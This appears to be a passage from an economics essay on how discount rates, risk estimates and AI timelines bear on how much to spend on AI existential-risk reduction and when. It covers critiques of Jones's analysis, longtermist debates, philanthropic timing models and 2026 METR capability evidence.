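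The asteroid estimate is rough, as Chevalier acknowledges. It counts a city-sized disaster in the US as though it killed the whole population. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. The estimate also covers only ten years, although the reduction in risk may be permanent. If the reduction lasts forever and the US keeps spending $300 million a year to maintain it, the implied value is about $0.9 million at a 2.2% discount rate and $1.3 million at 7%. Neither correction closes the gap, nor does any reasonable discount rate.

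The meaning of the gap is less clear. Chevalier suggests that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths it involves, or that they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether their government spends enough on such small probabilities. The second explanation seems more likely. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all. It is also hard to see why someone would pay ten times less to avoid dying because everyone else would die too. A government budget is weak evidence of such a preference, particularly here, because the asteroid search went largely unfunded for years after Congress ordered NASA to carry it out in 2005.

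Chevalier calls Jones's main conclusion seemingly "incontrovertible". The comment is more damaging as a prediction of what governments will do, because free-riding can keep a worthwhile programme from being funded without making it less worthwhile. When Americans stayed at home during the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost about 4% of GDP by Jones's estimate, they mostly protected themselves and people near them. A country that pays for AI safety research protects everyone, so others can benefit without paying. If it slows its own AI development instead, poorer countries may speed up theirs. Shulman and Thornley partly answer this, because they count only American lives and the package still passes their cost-benefit test.

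Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, also asks whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Lashkari adds that some AI disasters, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, might kill nobody, so their harm cannot be priced using the value of a statistical life (VSL), and that the risk estimates come largely from surveys whose wording critics consider slanted towards alarm. Lashkari suggests that a cautious society might judge each policy by the worst plausible probability instead of an average one. That would usually favour more spending if the doubt is about the size of the danger, and less if it is about whether safety work achieves anything.

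Lashkari argues that Covid precautions had a known cost and a fairly well-understood effect, whereas nobody is sure what money for AI safety would buy. Many of the proposed measures would also slow AI development, and a safety budget leaves out the benefits people would lose while they wait.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research during an 18-month period of rapid progress. More safety research means either worse service for customers now or a later arrival of better AI, and Gan measures both as discounted services that customers lose. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company goes at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services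 they would have received during the period. These probabilities are judgements, and the size of the reduction depends on them. The discount rate has little effect over so short a time. Services 18 months away lose 2.5% of their value at 1.7% a year, and just under 10% at 7%.

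## When the choice of rate changes which AI safety work is funded

Jones's recommendations, like Shulman and Thornley's, change little across ordinary discount rates, mainly because the benefits in both analyses arrive within about ten years. Some AI safety work is meant to produce benefits much later. When a funder has to choose between projects with different horizons, the choice may depend on the discount rate.

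### Three programmes with different horizons

Suppose a foundation has three proposals, each costing $100 million today. A testing programme would look for dangerous behaviour in new AI systems and respond to accidents, averting an expected loss of $150 million in ten years. An institutions programme would set up a regulator and an international inspectorate. These need decades to build up staff and authority, so the programme would avert an expected loss of $250 million in forty years. A lock-in programme would try to prevent irreversible bad outcomes, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power permanently. It would avert an expected loss of $1 billion in a hundred years. These numbers are hypothetical.

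| Programme | Value today at 1.7% | At 2.2% | At 3% | At 7% | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (150 in 10 years) | 127 | 121 | 112 | 76 | 4.1% |
| Institutions (250 in 40 years) | 127 | 105 | 77 | 17 | 2.3% |
| Lock-in (1,000 in 100 years) | 185 | 113 | 52 | 1 | 2.3% |

A foundation with 300 to spend would fund every programme at either bond estimate, only the testing programme at 3%, and nothing at 7%. With 100 to spend, it would choose the lock-in programme at the UK estimate and the testing programme at the US one. The two are worth the same at a rate of about 2.1%, so the half-point difference between the UK and US estimates is enough to change the choice. The institutions programme is never the best option, because whenever the rate is low enough for it to be worth more than testing, the lock-in programme is worth even more.

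The error range of the UK estimate is wide enough by itself to change whether the lock-in programme passes. The programme is worth 469 at the bottom of that range (0.76%), where it passes, and 75 at the top (2.63%), where it fails. The institutions programme also goes from passing to failing, as its value falls from 185 to 89. The testing programme passes throughout the UK and US ranges. If the errors are roughly normal, there is about a 13% chance that the true UK rate is too high for the lock-in programme to pass, and about a 40% chance that the true US rate is.

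The foundation could follow Weitzman and average the present values over the whole range instead of using the central rate. For the US, this raises the lock-in programme's present value from 113 to about 129 and leaves testing's at 121, which puts the lock-in programme ahead. But lowering its expected benefit from 1,000 to 900 would put testing ahead again. Nobody can estimate the benefit of such work to within 10%, so the two programmes are effectively tied at 2.2%, and a better estimate of the interest rate would not show which is better.

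The table treats the losses as fixed sums of money, as they might be for property damage. If the losses are deaths, and the value of preventing a death grows with incomes at 1.5% a year, the official 3% becomes a net rate of 1.5%. The three programmes are then worth 129, 138 and 226, so they all pass, although they all still fail at 7%.

The rate also matters less when the losses are spread over many years. A dictatorship that takes power in the next few years would start doing harm at once. If the lock-in programme averted a loss of 10 every year for a century, it would pass at every rate in the table, with a present value of 143 even at 7%. An analyst who describes a benefit as "a hundred years away", when it begins soon and lasts a hundred years, can therefore reject a programme that deserves funding.

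The dates are guesses. A regulator could prove useful in five years or never, though testing probably does pay off early, because it deals with systems that companies are about to release. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar division between detailed plans that use existing safety techniques, which look most valuable if powerful AI comes soon, and building up an AI safety community in China, which looks better if it comes late, partly because that would take a long time.

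At the US estimate, the institutions programme passes only if the loss would otherwise come within 42 years, so a three-year error in the date could reverse the decision. At the UK estimate, the limit is 54 years. Uncertainty about the date slightly raises the programme's value, because an earlier loss raises it by more than an equally delayed loss lowers it. At 2.2%, the programme is worth 105 if the loss is certain to come in 40 years, and 115 if it is equally likely to come in 20 or 60.

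### What later generations are worth

Much of the benefit of preventing an irreversible disaster would go to people who are not yet born. To put a value on their lives, one can call the value of everyone's life this year one unit and assume that it grows at a rate g, as people become richer or more numerous. Each year there is also a hazard rate h of extinction, which ends the stream. With a discount rate of r, each year then counts for about r − g + h less than the year before. The sum over all future years is

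value of the future = 1 / (r − g + h)

measured in years of today's flow. The table uses growth of 1.5% and, for its first column of results, a hazard of 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern review. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that Stern's hazard is at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, so another column uses 0.01%.

| Discount rate | Value of the future, hazard 0.1% | Hazard 0.01% | Gain from halving the 0.1% hazard forever |
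|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 333 years | 476 years | 67 years |
| 2.2% | 125 years | 141 years | 8 years |
| 3% | 63 years | 66 years | 2 years |
| 7% | 18 years | 18 years | 0.2 years |

Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance of extinction this year by one in a million and doesn't change the risk in later years. Jones's value of a statistical life, $10 million for someone with 40 years left, implies $250,000 per year of life, or about $82 trillion a year for 330 million Americans. If we include later generations of Americans, the programme is worth about $27 billion at a discount rate of 1.7%, $10 billion at 2.2%, $5 billion at 3% and $1.5 billion at 7%. If it cost $8 billion, its benefits would exceed its cost at both bond estimates (1.7% and 2.2%) but at neither official rate (3% and 7%).

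Work that makes the world permanently safer is much more sensitive to the rate, as the last column of the table shows. Halving the hazard forever is worth eight times as much at the UK estimate as at the US one, and about 400 times as much as at 7%. The gain grows roughly with the square of 1/(r − g + h), because a low rate raises both the value of each later year and the value of a hazard reduction that continues in those years. Anyone who funds institutions because they might last for centuries is relying heavily on a low discount rate.

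If r is at or below g − h, which is 1.4% here, the sum is infinite, because the flow grows at least as fast as discounting and extinction shrink it. Stern's discount rate was exactly 1.4%. Both of Farmer and colleagues' error ranges extend below that level, though the US range only just does (1.35%), so averaging the value of the future over either range gives infinity.

That result assumes that growth never stops. Growth of 1.5% for just 500 years would make the flow about 1,700 times as large as today's. If growth ended then, the future would be worth about 660 years of today's flow at a rate of 1.35%, 270 years at 1.7% and 124 years at 2.2%. Ending growth after 500 years barely changes the value at the US rate of 2.2%, but lowers it by a fifth at the UK rate of 1.7%, so even at the UK rate, part of the value depends on what happens after the year 2500.

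Such differences can change a decision, as a calculation about biology shows. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether faster science is worth having if it also brings forward engineered viruses that could end civilisation. In one version of the model, using subject experts' risk forecasts, it is not worth having if the future is worth more than about 100 years of current welfare. On the figures above, a funder would therefore slow science down at either bond estimate and speed it up at either official rate.

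But superforecasters, generalists who forecast at a professional standard, put the yearly extinction risk about 140 times lower than the experts did. Under their forecasts, slowing science makes sense only if the future is worth far more. The value of the future differs by a factor of only 19 between discount rates of 1.7% and 7%, so Clancy's result depends more on whose forecasts you believe than on the discount rate. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

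### Longtermists and the risk that remains

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, two of its best-known defenders, give later wellbeing the same weight as present wellbeing and would not use a bond yield for this purpose. They think the discount rate should cancel against growth when the benefit is survival, and that an analyst should value a later century less only because humanity may not reach it. The formula then becomes 1/h, so the value of the future depends only on the hazard, h.

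David Thorstad accepts all of this for the sake of argument and still doubts that reducing extinction risk has enormous value. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by Ord in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, which is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

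Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The gain is a tenth of a century. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1.8% gains the same amount, because the smaller cut protects a longer future. So a higher estimate of the risk gives no extra reason to reduce it by a given fraction. For a cut of a fixed number of percentage points, a higher estimate even weakens the case for acting, as in Growiec and Prettner's paradox.

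Economic growth does not make reducing risk very valuable if the risk is high. If each century is more valuable than the last by the same amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% a century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. An institution that lowered risk forever would not help much either. With a risk of 20% a century, lowering it by a tenth in every future century adds only five-ninths of a century's value, and lowering it by nine-tenths adds 45 centuries' value.

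Reducing risk now would be much more valuable if risk fell steeply after a dangerous period, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later century. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century without the later fall in risk. The gain drops to about three centuries if the danger lasts for ten centuries, and to 0.4 centuries if it lasts for twenty. Thorstad considers such a fall in risk poorly supported and concludes that people who believe the danger is great have trouble showing that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

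Critics reply that Thorstad is too confident that the risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes risks that last as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if humanity gets through its arrival safely, that danger may not return, and a friendly system could help remove other risks. The piece puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, but acknowledges that this estimate is subjective. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance of the risk falling to near zero.

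The mathematics supports the critics here, for the same reason that Weitzman averaged discount factors. If there is a 10% chance that later risk falls to 0.1% a century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about two centuries, twenty times Thorstad's basic result. But nobody has data to support the 10% figure, and if the chance were 0.1%, the gain would be only an eighth of a century.

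Discounting at a bond yield would make most of this dispute irrelevant. With growth of 1.5%, the US estimate leaves a net rate of 0.7%, so even a future with no risk of extinction is worth at most 143 years of today's flow. At the UK estimate, the limit is 500 years. The cut in risk worth 20 centuries in the time of perils is then worth at most about three years at the US estimate or ten at the UK estimate. Discounting at the UK estimate reduces the value of the future about as much as Thorstad's 20% risk of extinction per century. If that risk continues forever, with the same hazard every year and no other discounting, the future is worth about 450 years. Thorstad suggests that high risk reduces the need for controversial kinds of discounting, since it already limits how much the distant future counts.

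### Spending now or later

For a funder who has already decided to pay for safety work, the interest rate also affects when to pay, because the money earns the yield until it is spent. At a real return of 2%, a fund grows by about 10% in five years and can then buy about 10% more research, if the real cost of research stays the same.

The money may also arrive too late. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the decisive period for AI safety ends, after which spending achieves nothing. The chance that the money is still useful after five years is 0.9^5, or 59%. Even with the 10% growth, waiting has only about 65% of the expected value of spending now. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the funder learned enough in those five years to make each dollar do at least 53% more good.

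The next table shows how much of the money's value remains after five years under other assumptions. The 8.5% return is a historical figure for US shares, and 20% is roughly how fast the effective altruism movement's funds grew between 2015 and 2022. The movement pays for much AI safety work.

| Yearly chance that the decisive period ends | Return of 2% | Return of 8.5% | Return of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
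| 2% | 100% | 136% | 225% |
| 5% | 85% | 116% | 193% |
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 147% |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 82% |

At a bond yield of 2%, waiting is better than spending now only if the yearly chance of missing the decisive period is below about 2%. Choosing between 1.7% and 2.2% changes the value of a five-year delay by only 2.5%. The choice between bonds and a fast-growing investment matters much more, though a funder shouldn't count on returns of 20%. More than half of the $32.3 billion behind the growth estimate was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

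The growth estimate comes from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published a few weeks before that collapse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In the model, a single funder starts with $4 billion and can save it, spend it on research, or spend it on influence over AI developers. Research and influence build up over time but also fade. The chance that AGI goes well rises with both along an S-shaped curve, so money has the most effect in the middle and little effect when the world is hopelessly unprepared or already safe. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success.

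The best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the fund each year, while actual funders were spending at most 3%. The table gives approximate averages for 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI most likely by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–7% |

The column headings are median dates. Spending fast is worthwhile when the deadline is close, even if the problem is hard, but if the problem is hard and the deadline is distant, it is better to save until the fund can reach the steep part of the curve. For the same reason, a small fund should save more than a large one.

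The 2% annual discount rate in Cook and Corlouer's model represents the chance that another catastrophe, or some unknown change, makes the work useless, rather than a bond yield. Raising it makes the funder spend faster, because success in 2060 then counts for less. In the three-programme example, by contrast, a higher rate was a reason to reject long-term work. The return on savings is a separate input, which starts at 20% and falls to 8.5%. Lower returns of 5% or 10% reduce the best spending rate, but it stays above the actual rate at the time.

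These numbers are rough. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It also leaves out most of the safety research that other people would do anyway, which the researchers expect is its biggest weakness. In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an early date for AGI. The case for spending faster than 3% in 2022 was therefore stronger than the case for any particular rate.

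Both models treat donors as one funder with one level of patience. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies several funders who support the same cause but discount the future differently. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing at first and impatient ones spend nothing later. If impatient funders are already paying for the most useful work today, another dollar adds little now, so a patient funder saves it for the years when the others have run out of money. The impatient funders can spend everything early because they know the patient funders will pay for later work.

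The three programmes illustrate a similar division. A government that discounts at 3% would fund only the testing programme. A foundation that discounts at 2.2% would also rank testing first, but if the government pays for it, the foundation does more good by funding the lock-in programme. The foundation may still need to act now, because preventing a harm in a hundred years may require early action. The discount factor depends on when the harm would occur, but the money can stay invested only until the last date on which anyone can prevent it.

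Investing money to give later works best for causes that will still need it in fifty years. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. For AI, whether to wait depends mainly on how soon the decisive years will come.

### What the 2026 evidence does to the timing

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040. Evidence from late 2026 points to much earlier dates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. For a set of mostly software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

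Earlier the same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

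In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, relying on that assessment more than on any other source. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which implies a chance of roughly 30% to 60% over the next year. If the decisive period ended when such AI arrived, a funder who waited a year at a 2% return would keep, on average, about 40% to 70% of the money's value.

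The decisive period could last longer than that. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. Safety work might remain useful for years after AI can do most office jobs, and it might become cheaper if AI can do much of it.

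The dates are also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling time, AI would close that gap in about a year and a half. The decisive years would move well into the 2030s only if real-world abilities also improved much more slowly than benchmark scores. Naam argues that they do, based on OpenAI's data from June to October, which is a short period for measuring a trend.

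METR's trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that large equals only about four months of progress at the current pace.

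So the 2030 column in Cook and Corlouer's results, with spending of 25% to 35% a year, is now the most relevant, though even that date may be too late. Their exact percentages are out of date, as are their figures for the size of the fund, its returns and the cost of influencing AI companies. Funders still have a reason to keep some money in reserve. In the model, six months' warning before AGI, with 10% of the fund available to spend in that time, raised the value of the whole plan by 36%, and a year's warning with 20% available raised it by 56%. This reserve should be in safe assets that the funder can sell quickly, so a bond yield is the right measure of its return.

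Earlier dates also change the ranking of the three programmes. If the accidents that testing would prevent are two years away instead of ten, the testing programme is worth 145 at the UK estimate and 131 even at 7%, so it passes at every rate. The institutions programme loses value if AI transforms the world before the new bodies can work. A 50% chance of that cuts its expected benefit from 250 to 125, and its present value is then 64 at the UK estimate and 52 at the US estimate, so it fails at both. With the lower benefit, it would pass at the US estimate only if it averted the loss within about ten years.
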